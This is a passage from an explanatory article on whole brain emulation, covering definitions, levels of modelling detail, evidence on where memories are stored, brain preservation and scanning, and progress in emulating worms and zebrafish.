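# Whole brain emulation: feasibility, local position invariance, and the ethics of altering emulated people

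## What a whole brain emulation is

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the inner workings of one particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. The usual proposal, popularly called "uploading", is to scan a person's brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan and run it. Nobody has done this for a human, and existing models of worms, fish and flies leave out much of the biology. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, established most of the field's vocabulary. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, led by the physician Maximilian Schons, updated the roadmap.

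The brain computes with cells called neurons. A neuron has branching dendrites that receive signals and a long axon that sends them. Its membrane holds a voltage and has pores, called ion channels, that let charged atoms through. When the voltage passes a threshold, channels open one after another and a pulse called a spike, about a millisecond long, runs down the axon. The axon usually meets another cell at a synapse, where the spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter. This raises the next neuron's voltage (excitation) or lowers it (inhibition), and a neuron may sum thousands of these inputs at once. Synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear with use. Neuroscientists call this plasticity and think it is the main physical basis of memory. Neuromodulators such as dopamine act more slowly and widely, changing how readily whole populations of neurons respond for seconds or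 hours. The mix of ion channels differs between the parts of a cell and from one cell to the next, so in principle every neuron behaves in its own way, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and the map of which connect to which, and by which synapses, is called its connectome.

### Emulation and simulation

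The word "emulation" comes from computing, where one machine can run another machine's programs by reproducing its low-level functions in software. Sandberg and Bostrom carry the idea over. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, whereas an emulation mimics its internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description. They also give a strict version. Let a brain have a state x that changes by a rule f under inputs I, and that yields outputs O through a function g:

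x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A computer model has its own state X, rule F and output function G. The model simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F is the same as the brain's rule f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Because the states can be relabelled, the strength of a synapse can be stored as any string of bits, provided that the bits change as the synapse would.

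Taken literally, this definition excludes every model of a brain. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny initial difference grows until the outputs diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom respond that brains are noisy, so if a model's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, its behavior would be practically indistinguishable from one of the ways the brain might have behaved. An emulation would therefore do something that its original (the biological person whose brain was scanned) might well have done, but it would not predict what the original will do.

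Suppose somebody trains a language model on a person's diary. Schons points out in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that language models excel at imitating a person when given enough of that person's writing, speech or behaviour, so this one may write convincing new entries. It is still a simulation, because nothing inside it corresponds to the diarist's neurons or to how they interact.

A model's internal workings matter even when its outputs match those of another model. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, compare two ways of forecasting the weather. One extrapolates from the temperature and rainfall of previous days, the other computes the currents of the atmosphere, and both may get tomorrow right. The second should do better in conditions that the past data did not cover. Similarly, a diary covers very little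 of a life, so predicting how the diarist would respond to a bereavement, or learn Portuguese, requires a model that includes whatever produced the diary.

The amount of mechanism an emulation needs is partly a matter of convention. In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of the same report, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues set five conditions for a "minimal brain emulation". The model must cover approximately all of the brain's neurons, follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses, and include the diversity of cell types. It must also represent each neuron at least as a point neuron (a unit with a voltage but no shape) and run at the timescale of spikes. "Whole brain" means at least 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the volume; the threshold was 90 in an earlier version of the report. A human emulation could meet even the stricter threshold while omitting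 more than four billion neurons.

The five minimal conditions don't require the model to learn, contain neuromodulators or act like the animal it came from. The report grades a model's outputs on separate scales, which cover how complex its behaviour is, how much of a personality appears, whether it copes with unfamiliar situations, and whether it learns over seconds or over years. In his guide, Schons proposes a stricter standard that he calls "biologically faithful", though he grants that no official definition exists. His standard requires neurons with several electrical compartments, non-neural cells, interacting neuromodulators, full growth and pruning of connections, and a virtual body. A human emulation with synapses that cannot change could meet the five minimal conditions, but if plasticity is what stores memories, it would never form a new lasting memory.

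Sandberg and Bostrom approached likeness through a series of success criteria. The first are an inventory of the brain's parts, a complete scan and a database that combines them. Next is a model that shows generic brain activity, such as slow-wave sleep or waking, followed by one with the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species. An "individual brain emulation" must resemble its original more than it resembles any other brain, and retain most of the original's memories and skills. Resemblance is the easier requirement, since even a badly damaged copy might be more like its original than like anybody else. Further criteria concern whether the emulation has experiences and whether it is the same person as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom set these philosophical questions aside as poorly understood and hard to test.

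### From a living brain to a running model

Under current plans, researchers first record which neurons in a living brain fire, when, and in response to what. Electrodes detect individual spikes, but they pierce the tissue, and an implanted array usually covers at most about a thousand neurons, according to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*. Optical methods can record up to a million. Researchers engineer neurons to make a protein that glows when the cell is active, then film the glow through a microscope. They often film at only 1 to 30 frames a second, which is slower than neurons fire, and light scatters so much in tissue that they cannot see individual cells deeper than about a millimetre and a half. With optogenetics, researchers can also use light to control chosen neurons and watch what follows, which lets them learn about causes, while recording alone gives correlations.

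The 2008 roadmap had no such step. Sandberg and Bostrom listed three capabilities (scanning, interpreting the scan, and simulating the result) and expected to set the model's parameters from the scan. The field may have to return to a similar approach for large brains, because no foreseeable technology can record every neuron of a mouse at once, let alone of a human. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* therefore proposes learning in small animals how structure and molecules predict activity, then inferring the activity of bigger brains from their anatomy.

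The anatomy comes from dead tissue. Technicians fix the brain chemically, stain it with heavy metals to make the membranes visible, cut it into very thin sections and image these with electron microscopes at a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometres. A cubic millimetre yields about a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of images, and a whole human brain would yield roughly a million times as much. Expansion microscopy, a newer alternative that also requires dead tissue, uses a polymer to swell the tissue to many times its size so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve the fine branches.

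Software then aligns the pictures into a volume, follows every neuron from section to section and marks the synapses. It typically errs by splitting one cell into two or merging two cells into one, and people correct these mistakes by hand at great expense. Such errors could harm an emulated person. Linssen and Koene observe that if synapses hold memories, missed synapses could erase or distort them, and the emulated person would resemble a patient with retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before an injury.

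A wiring diagram does not run. To make it run, modellers give each neuron an equation. In a common point-neuron model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the voltage V obeys

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I(t)

where I(t) is the current that arrives through the synapses, V_rest the voltage of the resting cell, R the resistance of the membrane, and τ a measure of how slowly the voltage leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the computer registers a spike, resets V and delivers current to the neurons downstream. Somebody has to supply all these numbers, plus a strength for each synapse. Schons puts the total at hundreds or more for one digital neuron with a few synapses, and often at millions in detailed models.

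Modellers fit a brain model by adjusting its parameters until the digital neurons behave like recorded ones. A good fit doesn't prove that the parameters are right, because different sets can produce the same activity. Experimental data, more than hardware or algorithms, are therefore the main shortage, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*. Data on both the wiring and the activity of a single individual's brain are rarer still, according to the summary in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*. This makes it harder to copy a particular person, because parameters from other brains would pull the model towards an average brain.

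Finally, the model needs a body and surroundings so that it has something to sense and something to move. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that emulating the brain and some parts of the body is enough, and they consider how to supply sight, hearing, smell, taste and touch. Linssen and Koene allow for a robot body as well as a simulated one. In both cases, signals reach the sensory neurons, the emulation computes a response, and the body moves, which changes the incoming signals. An emulated person with a simulated body would have a location in a simulated room, which need not be related to the computer's location.

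### The ladder of detail

Any emulation has to stop at some finest scale and summarize everything below it. Sandberg and Bostrom adapted a scheme by John Fiala, a participant in the 2007 workshop that led to the roadmap, into eleven levels of detail. From level 4 to level 10, each level adds to the contents of the one before.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
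| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole brain areas as modules, and the links between them |
| 3 | Analog network population | Time-averaged activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Adds individual firing and changing synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Adds ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Metabolome | Adds concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
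| 7 | Proteome | Adds protein concentrations and gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | Adds the way proteins fit together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Adds the internal geometry of the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules | Adds the positions of molecules and their random behaviour |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

The computing power required rises steeply as you go down the table, while the understanding required falls. The mechanics of molecules is well known, but a programmer who wanted to replace a whole brain area with a module would have to know what the area does.

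The workshop's participants mostly favoured levels 4 to 6. Two thought a coarser model might do, and two thought early emulations might need elements from levels 8 and 9. This was an informal poll of a small group, so it is weak evidence. Whole brain emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation: at some level, the larger and slower processes must stop being sensitive to the details of the smaller and faster ones. Computers have this property, so an emulator can track bits and ignore electric currents, but turbulent fluids lack it. It is unclear whether brains have it. Stimulating a single neuron can sometimes change an animal's decision, but this shows only that single neurons can matter, not that single molecules do. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*,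 it is still unknown whether a faithful model needs molecular detail.

### Emulations and other digital minds

Like an emulation, a large language model is a vast set of numbers in a computer. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, compares scanning a brain to reading out the weights of an artificial network. But an emulation's numbers come from the brain tissue of one individual, whereas a language model's weights start out random and training adjusts them until the model's predictions match text that a great many people wrote.

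A mind designed from scratch would also differ from an emulation, because its engineers would need some theory of how intelligence works. Sandberg and Bostrom think emulation can largely do without one. It needs a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which they change, and thought should then emerge even if nobody can explain it. One intermediate case is a species-generic emulation, which would work like a human brain but not be modelled on any particular person.

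An emulation of a particular person copies someone with memories, relatives and views about what should happen next, and most of the hard questions start from that fact. The first is what the copy must contain to carry that person's mind. The second is which changes of position matter, and to whom, because an emulation can move in ways that a head cannot. Its body can jump across a simulated city, its data can cross an ocean between one thought and the next, and a second copy can run beside the first. In physics, local position invariance is the principle that a local non-gravitational experiment gives the same result wherever and whenever it is done. Asking for something similar in an emulated brain stretches the term beyond that use. Finally, an emulated person's state is stored in a file that its holder can edit, which raises the question of what the holder may alter and with whose consent.

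## Which structure of the brain carries the mind

To copy a mind, a scan has to pick up whatever in the brain holds that person's memories, skills and character. Supporters of whole brain emulation think that a description much coarser than every atom will do. Their argument has four premises:

1. Lasting physical structure holds memories, skills and character, so they survive a halt in the brain's activity.
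2. The structure that matters lies at or above some scale, and anything finer makes no lasting difference.
3. A scan can capture the brain at that scale.
4. From the scan, modellers can work out how the brain would behave.

If all four premises are true, a model built from a preserved brain could remember what the person remembered and act as the person would have acted. Whether it would have experiences is a separate question. One premise can be false while the others are true. For instance, a brain might store every memory in its synapses, but modellers might still be unable to tell when its neurons would fire.

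### Memory after the brain stops

The best evidence that memory doesn't need continuous brain activity comes from surgery. In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, surgeons cool a patient and stop the circulation, and the brain's electrical activity stops for a while. Patients wake without major damage to long-term memory or personality, according to *Structural brain preservation*, a 2024 review. Some avalanche survivors whose hearts stopped in the cold have also kept their memories and personalities. If memories consisted of an unbroken pattern of neural firing, these people would have lost them.

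Established memories don't seem to depend on a steady supply of new protein either. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) cite experiments that temporarily blocked protein synthesis. The block disrupted a memory during training or shortly afterwards, but had no effect on recall six or more days later.

In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) stopped brain tissue more completely. They replaced much of the water in slices of adult mouse hippocampus, a region that helps to form memories, with solvents that prevent ice. They then cooled the slices to −196 °C so fast that the liquid set as a glass (vitrification). When rewarmed after up to a week in this state, the slices became electrically active again and their synapses could still strengthen. After bursts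 of stimulation, responses at one well-studied synapse rose to 138 percent of their earlier level, compared with 158 percent in fresh slices. The two groups had only seven and eight slices, so the difference could be due to chance. The result shows that the machinery for storing memories can restart, but the experiment didn't test whether old memories survive, because nobody had taught the mice anything and looked for it afterwards.

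The only behavioural test used nematode worms. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026) describes an experiment in which the worms learned a response, were vitrified, and still showed the response after revival. One of the paper's authors ran the experiment, and no independent group has repeated it.

All of this concerns long-term memory. Holding a phone number in mind probably does depend on the momentary state of brain cells, so an emulated person might wake without any memory of the last minutes before the scan, as can happen after a concussion.

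### How fine the structure is

Neuroscientists have many candidates for the lasting structure. Learning might add receptors to a synapse or create new synapses. It might alter a neuron's ion channels, which changes how easily the whole cell fires (intrinsic plasticity). It might also thicken the insulation around axons or reshape the mesh of molecules outside the cells. Several of these changes could hold the same memory in parallel.

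Many synapses sit on spines, small bumps on the dendrites. Mature hippocampal neurons lose their spines when they get cold and regrow them in the same places when they warm up, so something other than the spine must mark its location. A scan of a chilled brain might therefore miss synapses that the living brain would have regrown, unless it also captured those marks.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists where they thought memories were stored. Between August and October 2024, they emailed researchers who had published on engrams (the physical traces of memories) and people with abstracts at a large computational neuroscience conference. They offered payment, and 312 people responded, 12 percent of the first group and 7 percent of the second, though only 230 finished the questionnaire. People with strong views on the subject may have been more likely to reply, although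 the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory. Two of the three authors work for organizations concerned with preserving brains or bodies.

A prominent 2016 review claimed a "clear consensus" that memories lie in particular assemblies of synapses. In the survey, 70.5 percent agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of connections and synaptic strengths rather than molecular or subcellular details. Yet a majority also thought that extracting a memory from a scan would, in at least some cases, require measuring the types and locations of individual biomolecules. The only features most respondents thought unnecessary to measure were those at the atomic level and below.

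These answers conflict less than they seem to, because a synapse's strength depends partly on how many receptors it has and of what kind. A memory could therefore consist of synaptic strengths even if reading them meant counting molecules. Still, nobody knows which feature of a synapse encodes memory the way a codon, a sequence of three DNA letters, encodes one building block of a protein.

The respondents were also divided on whether any static snapshot would be enough. Forty-six percent thought that at least one specific memory, such as the route through a maze, could in principle be read from a map of the whole brain that included its biomolecules, and 32 percent disagreed. Nearly half said that reading a memory would also require recordings of changing activity. Some doubters may accept that the structure holds the memory but think that nobody could decode it without such recordings.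 The survey didn't separate memories of events from skills, which may have a different physical basis.

### Preserving and scanning the tissue

A brain starts to break down soon after its blood supply stops, so it has to be preserved before any scan. In aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, technicians pump a fixative through the blood vessels to link proteins together and hold the tissue in place. They then add a cryoprotectant, which prevents ice from forming, and store the brain in the cold. The tissue never works again, but the procedure is meant to preserve the information in it.

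Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues report that the method preserves the connectome and the shapes of glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), and they expect it to keep proteins, fats and nucleic acids in place. It destroys the differences in ion concentration across cell membranes, but this loss is probably minor, because patients' memories survive deep hypothermic arrest, during which neurons also lose their normal voltages for long periods.

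Chemical fixation distorts the tissue it preserves. Korogod, Petersen and Knott (2015), in *Ultrastructural analysis of adult mouse neocortex comparing aldehyde perfusion with cryo fixation*, compared chemically fixed mouse cortex with cortex frozen very rapidly under high pressure. The chemical method shrank the space between cells and made glia look larger and more tightly wrapped around synapses. It also left fewer vesicles (packets of neurotransmitter) docked at the synapse ready for release. Software could correct for the distortion if it is regular. The lower vesicle count is more worrying because the number of docked vesicles affects how strongly a synapse acts, so a modeller who relied on the count could get the strength wrong.

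Human brains are also harder to preserve because of their size. Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2026), in *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains*, soaked three donated human brains in cryoprotectant and used CT scans to track its spread, which took about nine months to become even. In a first trial on samples of dog brain, the researchers moved the tissue to the freezer too early and ice damaged the white matter. They then tried a slower protocol, and electron microscopy showed that the fine structure stayed intact. But they used microscopy only on the small dog samples, and the human brains came from people who had been dead for roughly two to five days. Nobody has shown that a whole human brain stored in this way has a traceable connectome.

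Even with a perfectly preserved brain, the imaging method limits what can be learned. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* explains that electron microscopy shows membranes clearly but reveals little about which neurotransmitter a cell uses, which receptors a synapse has or where the ion channels are. Expansion microscopy can label chosen proteins while still resolving synapses. If only wiring and synapse size matter, existing methods capture roughly the right features but must be scaled up greatly. Existing connectomes would lack important information if memories depend on particular molecules, because they mostly omit those molecules.

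### Why one recording fits many brains

Even if a scan succeeds and modellers also have recordings of the living brain, different parameters can fit the same activity. Neuroscientists call this degeneracy.

Take two neurons, A and B. While A is active, it sends a steady current into B, and B's voltage follows the leaky integrate-and-fire equation given earlier. The voltage then rises above its resting value by R × I, the resistance of B's membrane multiplied by the current. An electrode records a rise of 2 millivolts (mV). Two models fit:

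| | Resistance of B | Current from A | Rise in B's voltage | Rise with an extra 10 picoamperes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak synapse | 200 megohms | 10 picoamperes | 2 mV | 4 mV |
| Strong synapse | 100 megohms | 20 picoamperes | 2 mV | 3 mV |

If the time constant τ is also the same, the two voltage traces agree at every instant, and further recording under the same conditions cannot distinguish the models. But if a third neuron adds 10 picoamperes and B's threshold is 3.5 mV above rest, B fires in the model with the weak synapse but not in the other. An emulation with the wrong pair of values could therefore pass every test based on the old recordings and still fail the first time it received a new input.

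Unrecorded neurons cause a similar problem. *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* (2017) gives the example of one neuron that excites another directly and also inhibits it through an unrecorded third. Adding a second unrecorded neuron barely changed the measured interaction. *Large Deviations Approach to Random Recurrent Neuronal Networks* (2020) shows that, in a model of two interacting populations, the recordings could determine only the sum of the squared couplings into each population. If the sum is 3, squared couplings of 1 and 2 fit the recordings as well as 2.5 and 0.5.

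Real neurons are degenerate too, which helps them keep working when conditions change but also makes them hard to control. According to *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026), cells that behave alike in isolation respond unpredictably to the same disturbance because their parameters differ.

A connectome can reduce the ambiguity. If the size of the synapse showed that A sends B 20 picoamperes, the recording would fix B's resistance at 100 megohms. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied how much a connectome reduces the ambiguity in large networks. They built a "teacher" network to stand for the brain and a "student" with the same wiring but unknown properties for its neurons. They then trained the student to match the activity of a sample of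 the teacher's neurons. Two of the teachers had wiring from real fruit fly circuits, one for movement in the larva and one for the adult's sense of direction.

In the 2024 preprint of this work, wiring alone was often not enough to determine what the network did. With recordings from a small number of neurons added, the student network predicted the activity of the rest well above chance, while a student without the wiring failed to do so. The number of neurons needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity (roughly, how many independent patterns it is made of), not on the size of the network. The fly's direction system has many neurons that together track which way the fly is facing, so recordings from a few of them reveal a good deal about the others.

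This is encouraging for large brains, where recording every neuron isn't feasible. But nobody knows how many dimensions a person's brain activity has over a lifetime, and any recording session covers few of the situations in a life. The teachers were also artificial networks that sent all their signals through their wiring, whereas real neurons send some by other routes.

### Signals outside the wiring

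The nematode *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and its wiring has been public for decades. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested how well that wiring predicts how the neurons affect each other. They engineered worms whose neurons could be switched on with light and glowed when active. In 113 immobilized worms, they stimulated one neuron at a time and filmed the others, measuring 23,433 pairs, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. Of these, 1,310 showed a response consistent enough to pass a strict statistical test.

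The researchers then repeated the stimulations in a computer model. They took its synaptic weights from the connectome and guessed from gene expression whether each synapse was excitatory or inhibitory. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to have a larger measured one. Over all pairs, though, the predictions were worse than guessing the average response every time (R² was below zero, where 1 is a perfect fit). When the researchers instead optimized the strength and sign of every connection in the wiring diagram, agreement improved but remained poor.

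Neuropeptides explain part of the gap. These small protein-like molecules can leave a neuron away from its synapses and diffuse until they meet a cell with the right receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally, and the responses agreed somewhat better with the wiring. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, but stimulating it set off strong responses in three types of neuron that should have stayed quiet according to the wiring model. In the mutants, those responses shrank or vanished. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate entirely outside the wiring.

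Some of the mismatch may have other causes. The engineered worms were less active than normal ones, the wiring came from different individuals, and the model's assumptions about timing may be wrong. Diffusing peptides may also be slower or weaker in a mammal's much larger brain. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that a connectome plus textbook assumptions isn't enough to emulate a worm. It is much weaker evidence against emulation from structure in general, because RID's peptides and their receptors are also physical structure, which a scan with molecular labels could find.

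### Summarizing the detail by cell type

Besides neuropeptides, an emulation may need to include electrical contacts between cells, glia, hormones, ion concentrations and the rules by which synapses change. *Connectomes*, a review from September 2026, adds that the simplest whole-brain models ignore how a dendrite combines its inputs and how excitable each neuron is. Emulation would be hopeless if it required measuring all of this separately for every neuron in a human brain.

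The usual reply is that neurons come in types. Cells of one type use similar genes, so they have similar channels and receptors, and researchers can measure a few in living tissue and apply the results to the rest. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used a similar approach in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* to model the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types. Neurons of the same type share electrical properties, and the strength per synapse is the same for every connection between two given types. This left only 734 unknown numbers, which they set by training the network to detect motion in video, without recordings of neural activity.

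The trained models agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Taken together, the best ten correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly to brightening or dimming light, and they identified the fly's known motion detectors. Networks with the right wiring but random values for the 734 numbers also predicted the responses to brightening and dimming correctly, but they did poorly on the direction of motion. The trained models' success therefore depended partly on knowing what the circuit was for, and nobody could write down a comparable task for a whole human brain.

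A model of mouse cortex also gives some support. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* (Ito, Haufler and colleagues, 2026) models about 67,000 neurons of the visual cortex, with electrical properties set by cell type. After training on responses to moving stripes, the model also handled natural scenes.

Whether average properties for each cell type are enough to copy a person depends on how the brain stores memories. Motion vision is much the same in every fly, but memories differ from one brain to another. If learning changes only connections and synaptic strengths, a scan can record these individually, and using averages for everything else does little harm. If learning also changes the ion channels of the neurons involved, giving each cell the average for its type would erase that part of the memory. The emulated person might then walk and talk normally but have gaps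 in their memory.

### Mandelbaum's dilemma

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum doubts that any convenient level exists. In *Everything and More*, he argues that the connectome would not be enough for a mind. Neuromodulators can make a neuron that fires steadily fire in bursts instead, or silence a whole circuit, and in *C. elegans* they act on every neuron and synapse. Drugs cause sleep, calm or hallucinations, probably without changing the wiring. Hormones such as testosterone affect aggression.

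Mandelbaum thinks anyone who accepts this must choose between two unattractive options. They can say that the function of the brain's parts is still what matters, but that the relevant parts are smaller than neurons, perhaps far smaller. Emulation then loses its main attraction, which was that engineers could copy a brain without measuring or understanding everything in it. Or they can accept the biological theory, associated with the philosopher Ned Block, that consciousness depends on the brain's specific biological machinery. In that case, an emulation might not be conscious, however detailed it was. Mandelbaum claims only that nobody has ruled this theory out.

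Mandelbaum's case against relying on the connectome alone is convincing, and the worm experiments strengthen it, but it doesn't establish that an emulation must copy the brain molecule for molecule. A drug that calms millions of neurons at once acts through its concentration and the receptors on each type of cell, and a model can represent both without tracking individual molecules. Level 6 of Sandberg and Bostrom's scheme already includes neurotransmitter concentrations. Mandelbaum's argument does raise the amount of data required, but it would threaten the whole project only if the effects of these chemicals depended on the positions of individual molecules.

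### Noise, analogue signals and software

Neurons are noisy. Ion channels open and close at random, and a spike that arrives at a synapse may release no transmitter. Programmers can include this randomness by having the program draw a random number for each spike to decide whether the synapse releases transmitter, with a probability of 0.3 if the real synapse does so three times in ten. The noise has to be the right size because it affects what the brain does. For example, it sometimes makes a neuron fire in response to an input slightly too weak to reach the threshold on its own.

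A computer can represent a neuron's signals with a limited number of digits because noise limits the precision that the neuron can use. This responds to critics who object that brains are analogue, with voltages and concentrations that vary continuously. If a voltage ranges over 100 millivolts and jitters by about 0.1 millivolts, it has about a thousand useful values, which fit in 10 bits. Standard computer arithmetic has at least 24 bits of precision.

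Small errors are more dangerous when they are all in the same direction. Sandberg and Bostrom's appeal to the brain's own noise works for random errors, which partly cancel. But if the model's learning rule made a synapse 0.1 percent too strong each day, and the error compounded, the synapse would be about 38 times too strong after ten years. An hour-long test would never detect the problem. Real brains have processes that pull runaway synapses back, so the emulation would need accurate versions of those too.

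A more radical objection is that brains have no software to copy. Engineers build scale separation into computers. For example, a chip treats any voltage close enough to the level for a 1 as a 1. There was no evolutionary pressure for brains to work this way. A synapse stores and processes information in the same place, and its chemistry changes as it works. On this view, the mind has no program separate from the neurons that could be run elsewhere.

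Emulation doesn't require a brain to contain a program, though the objection is right about how brains differ from computers. Meteorologists model the atmosphere well enough to forecast rain, and it has no software either. But modeling a physical process doesn't guarantee the same behavior, as copying a program exactly to another machine does, so modelers have to keep checking which details matter. If no clean line separates the details that matter in a brain from those that don't, emulations may improve gradually as they include more detail, with no point at which the copy is complete.

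### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked their respondents how likely it was that a brain preserved under ideal conditions would keep enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median estimate was 41 percent, but few people gave a figure close to that. The answers clustered around 10 percent and around 75 percent. Researchers who study engrams gave a lower median estimate than the others, 30 percent against 50, but the difference could have been due to chance.

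The respondents' median estimate was 40 percent that an emulation with the original's long-term memories could be made from a preserved brain if the only recordings came from other animals of the species. This is oddly high compared with the 41 percent for decoding a few memories, since an emulation would need far more information. The median rose to 62 percent when respondents were asked to assume recordings from the same animal. They were also asked to assume a map fine enough to show whatever stores memories, so the recordings may not account for the whole increase.

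For when somebody will have emulated at least one member of a species, the median answers were:

| Species | 10 percent likely by | 50 percent likely by | 90 percent likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The later dates are especially rough because the questionnaire had no options between 2095 and 2125, or between 2150 and 2200. Respondents' expertise didn't help predict how optimistic they were about preserved brains. Their guesses about what their colleagues would say predicted their own answers much better.

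An emulation that remembered something its original had learned would be far better evidence than these estimates. Researchers could then remove or average out one kind of detail at a time and see when the memory disappeared. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* proposes small-animal studies partly to find out which details a faithful model can omit.

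## How far emulation has come, from worm to human

Nobody has yet built an emulation that remembers something its original learned, even of a worm with 300 neurons. But the individual steps involved have improved a great deal. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, neural recordings now capture about a hundred times as much data per second as in 2008. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 in the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, by the report's estimate.

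| Animal | Neurons | Most recorded at once | Wiring mapped | Largest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About half | Whole nervous system, in about ten individuals | All neurons, with much of the biology missing |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | About 80 percent | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | Single circuits in detail; whole brain only in rough form |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Tens of thousands | Whole brain and nerve cord | Whole brain, with simplified neurons |
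| Mouse | 70 million | About 1 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2 percent of the brain | Nearly 10 million neurons of cortex, mostly without a measured connectome |
| Human | 86 billion | Tiny patches, in patients | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007 percent of the brain | 86 billion neurons, with guessed wiring |

The models get bigger down the table while the measurements behind them get thinner.

### The worm

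John White and colleagues traced the worm's neurons by hand on printed micrographs and published its wiring in 1986, after 15 years of work. They combined sections from several animals, so their map doesn't show the wiring of any single worm. This matters because even worms of the same age and sex can differ in 40 to 50 percent of their synaptic connections.

Recording a worm's neurons is hard because its body bends as it crawls. Atanas and colleagues (2023) filmed about 60 freely moving worms for 16 minutes each, at fewer than two frames a second, and followed around 150 neurons in each worm's head. Nobody has recorded 90 percent of a worm's neurons at once.

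The volunteer project OpenWorm, launched in 2011, built a model worm that crawls, but its signals run only from the neurons to the body, so the neurons get no feedback from the worm's movements. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds this feedback. It has 136 neurons with realistic shapes and 14 types of ion channel, and a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical as a real one does. When the researchers removed the synapses, it could no longer move forward properly.

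The removal test shows that the movement depends on the network, but it doesn't show that the network is like a worm's. Zhao and colleagues compared models of five neurons with electrical recordings from real cells. They adjusted the synapses of the whole network until its activity resembled calcium recordings, so that resemblance is a fit rather than a prediction. No model of the worm yet includes neuropeptides, although some neuropeptides trigger responses within seconds.

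Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modeling the biology. The networks could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. If errors kept shrinking at the same rate with more data, predicting two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, and the result would still be a simulation rather than an emulation.

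Critics of emulation ask, as Schons puts it, how anyone can hope to emulate something bigger when the worm's wiring has been public since 1986 and there is still no convincing digital worm. The usual answer is that researchers had only the wiring. They first controlled worm neurons with light in 2005, and large recordings came later. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed to stimulate every neuron systematically and measure how it responds to its inputs, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. If somebody does this and the digital worm still fails, the critics' argument will be much stronger.

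### The zebrafish larva

A young zebrafish is transparent, so a microscope can film nearly its whole brain. The public dataset ZAPBench contains two hours of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in a single fish, at about one frame a second. The fish's head was fixed in place, but the fish could flick its tail, and the scenery around it moved in response. One group has filmed 25,000 to 33,000 neurons at over 200 frames a second, fast enough to detect individual spikes, though so far in only one fish.

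Immer and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the next frames of the ZAPBench film. They held back one of the nine visual tasks the fish had performed and tested the network on it. The network predicted the next frame better than frames further ahead. Training it first on data from two other fish didn't help. This was a single early attempt, but if the result holds up, data from other animals may be of little use for copying an individual.

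Researchers have already used wiring to predict neural activity in this animal. When a fish looks to one side, a circuit in its brainstem keeps its eyes there. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) reconstructed about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses of this circuit in one fish, then built a very simple model in which a connection's strength depended on its number of synapses. The model correctly predicted the spread of responses to eye position in each group of neurons, as measured in 20 other fish. This is evidence that synapse counts carry information about function. But the prediction was about groups of cells in a circuit that fish share, so it doesn't show that anyone could recover what one fish has learned.

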